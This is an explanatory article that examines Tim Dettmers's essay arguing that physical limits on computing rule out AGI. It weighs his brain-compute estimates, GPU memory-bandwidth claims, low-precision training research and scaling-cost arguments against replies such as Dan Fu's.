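# Tim Dettmers's "Why AGI Will Not Happen": the argument from physical limits

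## The essay, its author and the earlier argument from the brain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do whatever humans can do. Many people mean only mental work, while some include physical work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans. In the best-known account of how it could arise, an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improvement speeds up the next. Researchers disagree about whether and when either will exist. Much of the disagreement is about methods, particularly whether larger versions of today's models would be enough. A smaller part is about hardware, including how much computing power will be physically possible and affordable, and whether that will be enough.

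Tim Dettmers published the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* on his blog on 10 December 2025. He is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. He argues that computation is a physical process with physical limits, that AI has nearly reached them, and that AGI and superintelligence look plausible only to people who ignore those limits.

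The argument uses a few technical terms. Most large AI models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations at once. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs per second. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Precision is the number of bits used to store each number in a model; fewer bits mean less data to move and less demanding arithmetic. Training uses data to set a model's numbers, and inference runs the finished model to produce output. A scaling law is a formula fitted to observed results that describes how a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data or model size grows.

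### Dettmers and the occasion for the essay

Dettmers is known for getting large models to run on little hardware. QLoRA, his best-known method, lets people adapt a large language model with less memory by storing the model's original weights at 4-bit precision. He also worked out how precision trades off against accuracy in inference, and Dettmers (2026) reports in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* that Nvidia later built those findings into its Blackwell GPUs. Many people outside research know him for his buying guide, *Which GPU(s) to Get for Deep Learning* (2023). In August 2024 he left this field to work on coding agents, AI systems that write and repair software, partly because he saw diminishing returns in efficiency research. He therefore has firsthand knowledge of the research behind his claim that the tricks with precision are nearly used up, but it gives him no special authority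 on primates, robots or the Chinese economy, which the essay also relies on.

Before writing the essay, Dettmers suggested in a Twitter thread that Gemini, Google's family of models, might signal a plateau in AI progress. Many people replied that he was too pessimistic and that scaling plainly worked, and the essay is partly his answer to them. He accepts scaling laws and thinks the Gemini models are good, but he objects to the cost of further scaling. He also criticizes the culture of the San Francisco Bay Area, where, in his telling, ideas from Oxford philosophy and from the rationalist and effective altruist movements circulate as thought experiments and nobody checks them against hardware.

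Dettmers disclosed in *Use Agents or Be Left Behind?* (January 2026) that more than 95% of the essay's text came from an AI model. He recorded himself talking, transcribed the recording, used AI to shape it into a post in his own style, and edited the result by hand.

By 15 December the essay had only four comments on the blog. One reader asked why Dettmers had left out analog chips, which might be far more efficient than GPUs, and suggested dementia care as valuable work for robots. Dan Fu replied more fully in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, which disputes the essay's hardware premises.

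### The argument in steps

Here are the premises in Dettmers's order, with the kind of claim each one makes.

1. Computing means moving data as well as transforming it, and moving costs more the farther the data travel. As transistors shrink, arithmetic gets cheaper faster than memory access does. (Physics, with some chip engineering.)
2. The transformer, the design behind current language models, already combines local calculation with the pooling of distant information about as efficiently as physics permits. (An engineering judgement.)
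3. Energy limits brains too. The human brain has reached its ceiling, and digital computing is close to a similar one. (Biology, then an analogy.)
4. In every field, linear progress takes exponentially growing resources. Physical resources get in one another's way, and new ideas mostly refine old ones. (A generalization about the economics of research, with a physical argument for part of it.)
5. GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018". Later gains came from one-off features such as lower precision and faster memory, and these have run out. (Engineering, part history and part forecast.)
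6. Rack-level optimization, meaning better ways of connecting many chips so that they share work, still helps. It will run out soon: "maybe 2026, maybe 2027". (An engineering forecast.)
7. Improving GPUs used to cancel out the exponential cost of scaling. They no longer do, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". (A forecast that rests mainly on economics.)
8. When scaling slows, better software and cheap open models can quickly destroy the value of expensive data centers. The benefits then go to those who spread useful AI through the economy. (Economics.)
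9. AGI in the full sense includes physical work. Data for training robots cost too much, and most of the tasks still open to them are not worth automating. (A definition, then economics.)
10. An AI system that improves itself also needs resources, so premise 4 holds for it, and its gains come in increments. (An inference from premise 4.)

Dettmers concludes that AGI "as commonly conceived" will not happen and that superintelligence is a fantasy.

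Only the first premise is strictly physics, and the physics of chips cannot complete the argument. A limit on computing rules out AGI only if AGI needs more computing than the limit allows, and the essay doesn't estimate how much AGI needs. The closest it comes is a comparison with the brain, which Dettmers had worked out at length ten years earlier.

### The energy ceiling on brains

Dettmers's biological premise is that the food available to an animal limits how many neurons it can feed, so closely that a primate's average calorie intake predicts its neuron count "within 99% accuracy". Humans got past the limit for other primates by cooking, which does some of the work of digestion in advance, but then they met a second limit. A pregnant woman feeds two brains, and if human brains were any larger, her gut could not absorb enough nutrients for both. Dettmers adds that this energy limit,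 not the width of the birth canal, stops human intelligence from going higher.

The research behind these claims supports a weaker version. In 2012 Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Suzana Herculano-Houzel calculated how large a body and how many neurons primates could sustain on raw food, given the hours in a day that they can spend eating, and found a trade-off between the two. They argued that cooking freed human ancestors from this trade-off. But calories alone do not determine the number of neurons, because an animal can use them to sustain a larger body instead. A gorilla is much heavier than a human and has a far smaller brain. In the same year Holly Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that the mother's metabolism, more than her pelvis, determines when human babies are born. That agrees with Dettmers about the birth canal. But their hypothesis is about the timing of birth, and a human brain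 does most of its growing afterwards, so a limit on what a pregnant woman can supply limits the adult brain at most indirectly.

Even if the ceiling is real, it applies to an organ that runs on about 20 watts and depends on what one body can digest, whereas a data center buys its energy. Dettmers wrote in an earlier post, *The Brain vs. Deep Learning* (2015), that the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, then the fastest in the world on the standard benchmark, drew 24 megawatts, or 1.2 million times as much as a brain. Electricity bills, power grids and cooling limit such machines, but at levels unrelated to primate digestion.

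The brain can also be used to argue that AGI is possible. It is a physical object with human intelligence that uses less power than many light bulbs, so physics permits one. When a reader of the forum LessWrong made a similar point in 2020, Dettmers answered that the brain packs its computation far more densely than silicon ever could. He said that a chip built that way would overheat, and that stacking memory in layers already ruins too many chips to be economical. Growing a brain artificially would require an understanding of its proteins that he thought our instruments would never give us. This is a reasonable argument that machines will remain less efficient than brains. But a less efficient machine could still match a brain if it can be bigger and use more power, and the question is then how much computing it would need.

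### The 2015 estimate

The 2015 post has a number for that. Its subtitle says that the singularity, the moment of runaway AI progress predicted by the inventor Ray Kurzweil among others, is "nowhere near". Dettmers thought that Kurzweil had relied on an outdated picture of the neuron as a simple switch. Neuroscientists had known for some years that dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals, produce electrical spikes of their own, and experiments in 2013 had shown that these spikes matter for processing information. He concluded that a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network, the kind of AI model then in use for recognizing images, and he counted operations accordingly:

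86 billion neurons × 200 firings per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (250 dendritic branches × 5 time steps) ≈ 10²¹ FLOP/s

Synapses are the connections between neurons, and the time steps account for signals that linger in the cell. Dettmers called the result a lower bound because it leaves out gene regulation, protein signaling and much else.

Dettmers then estimated when a supercomputer would match the brain. Tianhe-2 reached 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a benchmark that resembles practical work, so computing power had to double 21 more times. He gave three dates: 2037 at the pace of Moore's law, 2053 at the average pace of the previous 60 years, and 2078 if computing power doubled only every three years, as network bandwidth did. The first date is optimistic because it implies a doubling about every year, while Moore's law usually means every two. He found dates after 2080 more realistic.

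Dettmers had already made much of the later essay's argument in 2015. He wrote then that moving data to the arithmetic circuits took longer than the arithmetic, that memory bandwidth was almost static, and that nothing in prospect after stacked memory would raise it further. He expected transistors to approach the size of a few atoms around 2025. AI has therefore progressed rapidly for a decade with the bottleneck in premise 1 already in place. He also made no allowance in his projection for lower precision or for arithmetic units designed for neural networks, both of which he later listed among the one-off features that kept GPUs improving. He may be right that those particular features are exhausted, but he did not foresee them in 2015.

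Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, checked the multiplication in 2021 and found that it inflated the result. The formula pairs every synapse with every branch of the neuron, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A sensible simulation would process each branch separately and pass on a summary, so the computations for synapses and branches would be added instead of multiplied. It would also keep a running record of the neuron's state, which removes most of the 25 combinations of time steps. Most synapses are also inactive at any given moment. Together, these corrections reduce the figure by a factor of about 50,000. Byrnes argued only against the 10²¹ figure and did not offer his own estimate. He deferred to Joseph Carlsmith's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, in which several methods gave estimates between 10¹² and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The fastest supercomputers already exceed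 the top of that range.

Byrnes's other, more basic objection is that building AI on the brain's principles is far easier than understanding the brain in all its detail. Simulating a brain and matching what it does are different tasks. If a faithful simulation would take 10²¹ FLOP/s, then that much computing is enough for human intelligence, provided the simulation works, but less might also be enough. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, and nobody would work out the minimum computing power it needs by simulating the neurons of someone doing sums. So even a correct version of the estimate could not serve as the lower bound that Dettmers needs.

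Dettmers anticipated this objection. In the post he discusses a comparison he associates with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that airplanes fly well without copying birds. He grants that it has some truth but thinks it addresses the wrong question, since nobody needs to copy every detail of the brain and the difficulty is knowing which details matter. Earlier in the post he answers the claim that better algorithms could manage with less computing power than the brain. He argues that evolution has ruthlessly optimized the brain because it consumes so much food, and that people who do not understand how it learns should not expect to beat it. This has some merit as a warning against overconfidence, but evolution was saving energy and space in an animal that had to survive, and a data center is under no such pressure to be small. In 2015 it was an open question whether algorithms that needed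 less computing power existed, and the computing power needed to copy neurons could not settle it.

### The 2020 forecast

Five years later Dettmers, by then a PhD student at the University of Washington, went further. In *Forecasting Thread: AI Timelines*, a LessWrong discussion in which people posted their probabilities for human-level AI, he wrote that AGI "will be physically impossible with classical computers". The comment is undated, but he describes the 2015 post as five years old, and neighboring entries were edited in late August 2020. He listed the size of atoms, the heat a surface can shed, errors in printing small circuits, the speed of light, and the way fast on-chip memory slows as it grows. He wrote that all these limits would be hit "within a couple of years", after which models would "not improve much further". The only route to AGI he left open was quantum computing, around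 2035 to 2037, and if that failed, he thought AGI would never come.

Another participant in the thread responded to the argument about the speed of light. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next, and light travels 1,500 kilometers in that time. A computer could be roughly as big as the moon before the speed of light made its connections slower than a brain's. Delay is therefore not a fundamental obstacle, but this response doesn't address the stronger part of Dettmers's case, which concerns the resources needed to move large amounts of data.

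Dettmers's own later work shows that his forecast about models was wrong. When he took up coding agents in 2024, a small open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) solved practically none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. Without needing a better chip, he raised its score to 24%, close to that of the much larger GPT-4o at the time. He says the first gains came from software around the model that corrected misspelled function names and closed tags the model had left open. By January 2026 he was advising readers that agents should write more than 90% of their code and text. His other prediction in the thread, that "two orders of magnitude of additional capability" were realistic, is hard to judge because he did not say what he was measuring.

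Dettmers's forecast also depended on his definition of AGI. In 2020 he meant a system that makes no "silly" mistakes and responds as a competent human would. If such mistakes were allowed, and the system only had to solve problems better than humans on average, he said he would roughly agree with another participant, Ethan Perez. Perez gave a 25% chance that scaling and combining existing methods would produce AGI, with 2029 as the median date if they did. The difference between "physically impossible" and that forecast came from how reliable the system had to be. By 2025 Dettmers's definition also required the ability to do physical work.

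## Moving data, and whether GPUs have stopped improving

A processor can calculate only with numbers that have reached its arithmetic units, and most of a large model's numbers are stored some distance away. On Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, the arithmetic units are divided into 132 groups, each with its own 256 kilobytes of fast memory, the L1 cache. All the groups share a 50-megabyte L2 cache. The GPU's 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the chip. A number passes from HBM through L2 to the group that needs it. Published timing tests found a wait of about 40 clock cycles for data in L1, 260 for L2 and nearly 500 for HBM. Ordinary computer processors usually also have an L3 cache, which Nvidia's data-center GPUs lack.

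Dettmers points out that the caches all use the same technology, and that the larger ones are slower because signals have farther to travel. HBM is slower still, partly because it is a different and denser kind of memory. According to *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022), a GPU takes more than 100 times as long to load a number as to perform one operation on it. GPUs hide much of this wait by working on other data, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

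His more specific claim, that movement "scales quadratically with distance", holds only for the delay on a bare wire. Doubling the wire's length doubles both its resistance and the charge it has to carry, so the delay quadruples. Chip designers avoid this by placing small amplifiers, called repeaters, along the wire, which makes the delay proportional to distance. The energy needed to send a bit is roughly proportional to distance with or without repeaters. Area does grow with the square of distance, but this helps the designer, because doubling the distance on a flat chip gives access to four times as much memory.

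The premise still holds after this correction, because the resources needed to move data still grow, though linearly. There is also good evidence that memory is becoming more expensive relative to logic. When the chipmaker TSMC moved from its 5-nanometer process to the N3E version of its 3-nanometer process, logic circuits shrank considerably, but the memory cells used for caches did not shrink. But Dettmers exaggerates when he writes that putting 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) on a chip would be easy and that only memory makes it useless. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs perform about 10¹⁶ operations per second at 4-bit precision and draw about 1,200 watts. At that efficiency, his chip would draw 1.2 megawatts.

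### A worked example

Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, or 70 GB in all, on one Blackwell GPU of the kind Nvidia sells in its GB200 systems. Its published memory bandwidth is 8 terabytes per second, and its peak at 8-bit precision is about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read every parameter. With a single user, the speed therefore cannot exceed

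8,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 114 tokens per second.

Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so each token takes 140 billion FLOPs. The GPU then performs 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, described the same lower limit on response time in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Serving many users together helps because the GPU can read a parameter once and use it for all of them. If nothing else had to move, about 310 users would bring the GPU to its peak. But each user also needs a separate key-value cache, a record of the conversation so far that the model reads for every new token. In a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, at 8 bits, this cache takes 1.3 GB for a conversation of 8,000 tokens. With 64 such conversations, the GPU must read 154 GB per step. Each user then gets at most 52 tokens per second,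 and utilization, the share of peak FLOP/s in use, reaches about 9%. Even with unlimited users and memory, utilization would level off at about 17%.

Training reuses each parameter many times after loading it, because each step processes millions of tokens at once. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes large-scale training as limited by arithmetic, and inference with few users or long texts as limited by bandwidth. Data movement eventually limits training too, because the steps must run one after another and each takes a minimum time. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* puts that limit at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP per training run on modern GPU setups. The lower figure is about 150,000 times the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that *Slowdown After 2028* estimates for GPT-4.

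### Is the transformer close to optimal?

A transformer alternates between attention, which lets each token collect information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's numbers separately. Dettmers thinks that any useful computation needs both operations and that the transformer performs them in nearly the simplest way, which makes it "close to physically optimal". He thinks changes to attention can bring only very small gains.

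This is a good argument that any successful design will need both operations, but it does not show that the transformer performs them as efficiently as possible. To show that, Dettmers would have to establish the minimum data movement needed for a given quality of prediction, and he does not. A design that predicted equally well while moving several times less data would count against him.

Some recent models use attention in only a few layers. An Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters, used in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026), has 24 feed-forward layers, 24 Mamba-2 layers and only 4 attention layers. Mamba-2 is a state-space design, which keeps a summary of fixed size instead of the growing record that attention keeps. If the 70-billion-parameter model above used attention in the same proportion, each user's record would shrink from 1.3 GB to about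 0.2 GB, and the 64 users would get nearly twice as many tokens per second. (This leaves out the small fixed summaries.) Dettmers could answer that Nvidia kept some attention layers, and that a factor of two is compatible with "close to". But the savings grow with the length of the text, and attention uses the most resources on long texts.

### How few bits are enough

Lower precision is another way to move less data, and here Dettmers relies on his own research. He and Zettlemoyer asked which precision gives the best accuracy for a fixed total number of bits, so that a model with 30 billion parameters at 8 bits would be compared with one with 60 billion at 4 bits. They ran more than 35,000 experiments on models from five families, with 19 million to 176 billion parameters, at 3 to 16 bits, and measured accuracy on four language tasks. For a given total number of bits, accuracy improved steadily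 as precision was lowered to 4 bits and got worse at 3, where the largest models in two families did little better than chance.

In the essay, Dettmers treats this result as settling which number formats are optimal. He and Zettlemoyer were more cautious in the paper. They reduced the precision of only the stored parameters, did the arithmetic at 16 bits, and warned that their conclusions would not carry over to services handling many users at once. Apart from a small comparison, they tested only methods that round the parameters without using data. In that comparison, a method that does use data gave better predictions at 2 bits than theirs did at 3, and they called precisions below 4 bits a promising direction.

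Training at low precision is harder, because rounding errors also affect the corrections from which the model learns. Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small models and found that lower precision acts like a loss of parameters. If all parts of a model with *N* parameters use *P* bits, it behaves as if it had

*N*(1 − e^(−*P*/γ))³

parameters, where γ is a constant fitted to the results. Since they took the cost of training to be proportional to *P*, they could solve for the best precision, which came out at 7 to 8 bits. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times larger to compensate. They also found that models trained on more data suffer more from rounding afterwards, which makes Dettmers's 4-bit result less secure for today's heavily trained models.

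Later researchers disputed the formula. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that it fits poorly for the floating-point formats that GPUs use at low precision. *Quartet* (2025) fitted a different law, which implies that 4-bit training might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3. Nvidia researchers then trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in a 4-bit format in which each block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that the model scored 62.58% on a demanding test of general knowledge, compared with 62.62% for a version trained at 8 bits. Its final prediction error was slightly more than 1.5% higher than the 8-bit version's.

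Other papers report similar gaps. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) found that Llama models with 8 billion parameters finished 0.87% to 4% behind 16-bit training, depending on the recipe. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) reports gaps below 1% for two models on Huawei's chips. Nvidia's much longer run in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) had an average gap below 0.4%, but the researchers measured it by switching copies of the model to 16 bits for short stretches, so it doesn't show how a model trained at 16 bits from the start would have done. 4-bit training also doesn't work throughout a network. Agrusa and colleagues saw training of the 8-billion-parameter model break down after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4 bits, and they had to keep the last 15% of the network at 16 bits.

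Lower precision also speeds up training much less than it speeds up multiplication. Blackwell GPUs multiply 4-bit numbers four to six times as fast as 16-bit ones, but training ran only about 20% faster in *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), which kept the stored parameters and many other steps at higher precision. A small loss in quality can cancel that gain. In the scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, prediction error falls with roughly the 0.05 power of computing, so making up for a 1% increase in error takes about 22% more computing.

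*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) also supports Dettmers. It argues that some rounding error remains however long training lasts, so this error matters more as others shrink. If 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 16-bit, then under the paper's scaling law, returning the whole model to 8 bits becomes the better choice at around 5 × 10²² FLOP, far less than GPT-4's training compute. The largest experiments were about 300 times smaller than that threshold, so this is a long extrapolation.

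Dettmers is probably right that lowering precision further can bring little more improvement. Going from 16 bits to 4 cut the amount of data to a quarter, and even 1-bit storage that worked perfectly could only do that once more.

### GPUs since 2018

Dettmers writes that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018" and that six "one-off features" have kept them improving since. Three of these are lower precisions (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit). The others are Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers), HBM, and the TMA (a unit that moves blocks of data without occupying the arithmetic units). But only the TMA, 8-bit precision and 4-bit precision came after 2018. Nvidia's P100 had fast 16-bit arithmetic and HBM in 2016, and the V100 added Tensor Cores in 2017.

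Comparing later GPUs with the V100 at 16 bits therefore excludes most of the items on the list. The technical figures below are Nvidia's, except for Rubin's power draw, which comes from press reports. The prices are rough market figures because Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for these GPUs.

| GPU | 16-bit FLOP/s | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) | Price | FLOP/s per dollar | Bandwidth per dollar |
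|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 0.125 × 10¹⁵ | 0.9 | 300 | $10,000 | 12 billion | 90 MB/s |
| A100 (2020) | 0.31 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 | 400 | $15,000 | 21 billion | 130 MB/s |
| H100 (2022) | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 3.35 | 700 | $30,000 | 33 billion | 110 MB/s |
| Blackwell, GB200 (2024) | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 8 | 1,200 | $35,000 | 71 billion | 230 MB/s |
| Rubin (2026) | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 22 | 1,800–2,300 | not public | – | – |

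GPU performance per dollar kept improving after 2018. From the V100 to Blackwell, 16-bit arithmetic per dollar rose nearly sixfold, or about 28% a year. In a separate 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated a similar improvement of about 30% a year, and about 40% a year for energy efficiency. Performance per dollar understates the technical improvement because prices include Nvidia's profit margin, which grew sharply during the AI boom.

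Other columns support Dettmers's argument better. Bandwidth per dollar rose only about two and a half times over the same period, and it fell between the A100 and the H100. This is the figure that matters for the single user in the worked example. Power quadrupled, so arithmetic per watt improved only fivefold while arithmetic per GPU improved twentyfold. Blackwell also gets part of its gain from joining two large chips in one package, which improves the product more than the underlying circuits.

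Rubin, which Nvidia scheduled for the second half of 2026, gives mixed evidence. Its 16-bit arithmetic per watt is about the same as Blackwell's or slightly worse, as Dettmers would expect. But its bandwidth is 2.75 times as high, and the 70-billion-parameter model could serve its single user at up to 314 tokens per second. Dettmers mentions better HBM and packaging as minor exceptions, but they relieve the bottleneck on which his argument depends. Pope was also pessimistic about memory when discussing long texts, saying that HBM is "not getting hugely better". That is fair for capacity, since Rubin has 288 GB, the same as the last version of Blackwell.

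Dettmers expects more from rack-level optimization, but only until 2026 or 2027. Older Nvidia servers linked eight GPUs at full speed, while a Blackwell rack links 72. Splitting the 70 GB model over eight GPUs lets each one read an eighth of it, which raises the limit for a single user to about 900 tokens per second, before accounting for communication delays. Linking many GPUs matters even more for mixture-of-experts models, which divide their feed-forward layers into many "experts" and use only a few for each token, because the experts can be placed on different GPUs. Pope explained that one rack sets the practical size of such a layer, and that this has pushed manufacturers to link more chips. A commenter in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses at least 320 GPUs for each copy of its V3 model when generating text.

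This kind of gain is limited because spreading the parameters across more GPUs does not shrink the users' key-value caches. In the worked example, the 17% ceiling on utilization applies to every GPU in the rack. It is less clear whether racks will reach the limit by 2027. In March 2025 Nvidia announced a rack planned for 2027 with 144 GPU packages, twice as many as in a Blackwell rack.

### Fu's reply

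Dan Fu thinks the larger opportunity is in the chips people already have. He is an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and vice president of kernels (the low-level programs that run on GPUs) at Together AI. The company sells inference, so it benefits if customers believe better software can make GPUs much faster. Together AI's *Research POV* summarized his essay *Yes, AGI Can Happen* in December 2025. Fu argues that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their GPUs' peak FLOP/s, and that inference often uses less than 10%. He expects better software, designing chips and models together, and 4-bit training to close much of that gap. He adds that existing models lag behind the newest hardware.

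Going from 20% to full utilization would be a fivefold gain, but nobody gets near 100%. Meta reported 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model, which it trained at 16 bits on up to 16,000 GPUs. That model used all its parameters for every token, whereas DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 are mixture-of-experts models, which do less arithmetic for each byte they move between GPUs. A doubling therefore looks realistic for training, and a larger gain would need new methods.

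This gain cannot simply be multiplied by the one Fu hopes for from 4-bit training, because utilization is a fraction of the peak and 4-bit arithmetic raises the peak. Suppose a 16-bit run at 40% utilization switches to 4 bits, which quadruples its peak, but it runs only 1.2 times as fast. Its utilization drops to 12%. By Fu's measure there is now more room for improvement, but most of the added room is arithmetic units waiting for data or for steps that still run at higher precision. Dettmers therefore has a point when he complains about FLOPs that memory cannot supply with data.

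The same goes for inference. The worked example reached only 9% with 64 users and perfect software, so a single-digit figure can result from the memory bottleneck rather than careless engineering. Programmers can get around part of the bottleneck with methods such as speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so that one reading of the parameters can yield several tokens. Together AI has its own version, which Fu discussed with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026). Different hardware can also help. Cerebras, which came up in their conversation, builds a processor the size of a dinner plate with 44 GB of memory on the chip itself, so the 70 GB model would need two. Its bandwidth is 21,000 terabytes per second, more than 2,000 times Blackwell's.

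In the podcast, Dettmers again stressed the movement of data between memory and processor, while Fu stressed the unused capacity. Their positions are more compatible than their essay titles suggest, because moving data is a large part of why the capacity goes unused. They disagree about how much of that capacity engineers can recover. For training, Meta's figures suggest a gain of about a factor of two with known methods. For inference, the answer depends on the length of the conversations, the number of users and the design of the model. Both the hybrid models and Rubin's faster memory show that the limit can still change.

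## What further scaling costs, and how long it can continue

Dettmers accepts scaling laws and objects only to the cost of further scaling. He argues that while GPUs improved exponentially, developers "invested roughly linear costs to get linear payoff". He says that costs now grow exponentially and that further improvement will become "physically infeasible" within a year or two.

The period he describes ended earlier than he thinks. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) describes decades in which the computing that neural networks needed grew about as fast as computing got cheaper, so their cost stayed roughly stable. From 2012 to 2019, however, the computing behind leading systems grew about tenfold a year, far faster than chips improved, and developers made up the difference by using more machines. AlexNet, the image-recognition network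 that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, trained on two GPUs for five or six days. NoisyStudent, a leading image-recognition system of 2019, trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's TPU chips. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010, which averaged 4.4-fold a year, to higher spending.

Costs were therefore already growing exponentially while GPUs were improving. This weakens the claim that the trend changed sharply around 2018, but it also means scaling has long depended on rising budgets, which cannot grow several-fold a year indefinitely.

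### What a scaling law implies

Some of a language model's prediction error comes from the unpredictability of text, and no model can remove it. The rest is the reducible loss, *L*, which falls as training compute, *C*, grows:

*L* = *A* · *C*^(−α)

Researchers fit the constants *A* and α to observed results. In OpenAI's 2020 law, the exponent α is 0.05, so cutting the loss by 10% takes (1/0.9)²⁰ ≈ 8 times as much compute. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ ≈ 1 million times as much.

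The compute needed to reduce error depends heavily on the exponent. OpenAI's formula had no separate term for the unavoidable error, but DeepMind's later "Chinchilla" law does. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses that law to get an exponent of about 1/6 for the reducible error. With that exponent, cutting the reducible error by 10% takes 1.9 times the compute, and halving it takes 64 times. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, a 64-fold increase in compute takes about two and a half years, and a millionfold increase takes more than eight.

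Whether a power law supports Dettmers's claim that "linear progress needs exponential resources" depends on how one measures progress. If progress means equal percentage cuts in loss, each cut multiplies the compute by the same factor, and the claim is exactly right. If it means equal absolute cuts, compute must grow even faster than he says. With α = 0.05, cutting loss from 1.0 to 0.9 takes 8 times the compute, from 0.9 to 0.8 takes 10.5 times, and from 0.8 to 0.7 takes 14 times. If progress means useful work, the power law can't settle the question until someone connects loss to usefulness.

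Thompson and colleagues made an earlier form of Dettmers's argument. They reasoned that, in theory, halving a flexible network's error takes at least four times the data, and that the number of parameters must grow along with the data. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so it rises at least 16-fold. They then collected 1,058 papers and found that compute grew even faster in practice. On ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, it grew with roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took about 500 times as much compute. An exponential curve fitted their data about as well as a power law, but the two give very different results when extended. Reducing the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would cost about $10¹¹ on the power law and $10¹⁹ on the exponential. They concluded that deep learning would have to become much more efficient or stall.

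### Small gains in accuracy and long tasks

The main reply to this pessimism is that small gains in accuracy can produce large gains in usefulness. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, imagine a task of many steps in which the model gets each step right with probability *p* and a single error ruins the result. The model finishes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*, so the length it can finish half the time is

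*H* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

*H* is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 at 99.9%. A test of single steps would show an improvement of only 0.9 percentage points, although the model could handle tasks ten times as long.

Progress still takes a lot of compute. When *p* is close to 1, *H* is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling the task length requires halving the error rate. If errors fell in proportion to reducible loss, halving them would again take 64 times the compute, or a million times with the smaller exponent. But the formula does show that improvements too small to notice on a short test may be worth paying for.

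Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could stay accurate on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for longer, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, though the researchers tested at most four sizes from any one family.

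They also found that models made more mistakes in later turns when the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier ones. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, but not in Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering. In another test, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Large models that answered directly managed no more than six. With written reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Much of the gain in length thus came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and from extra computing at inference.

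Real tasks do not fit the assumption of independent steps very well. A constant accuracy of 99% would have carried Qwen3-32B through 69 turns. In the other direction, an agent writing software can run its program, notice a mistake and fix it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides further evidence. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, at which the model succeeds half the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Random errors at a constant rate would have produced mixed results on nearly all the tasks. So for many tasks, the model either has the necessary skill or lacks it.

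### Money, chips and algorithms

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs 3.5-fold. Compute per dollar has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, from all sources combined. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, mostly in one jump when Blackwell arrived.

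Better algorithms add to this by getting more from each FLOP. *But won't we run out of data*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2.8 a year. Multiplying that by the growth in training compute gives about 14-fold annual growth in "effective compute".

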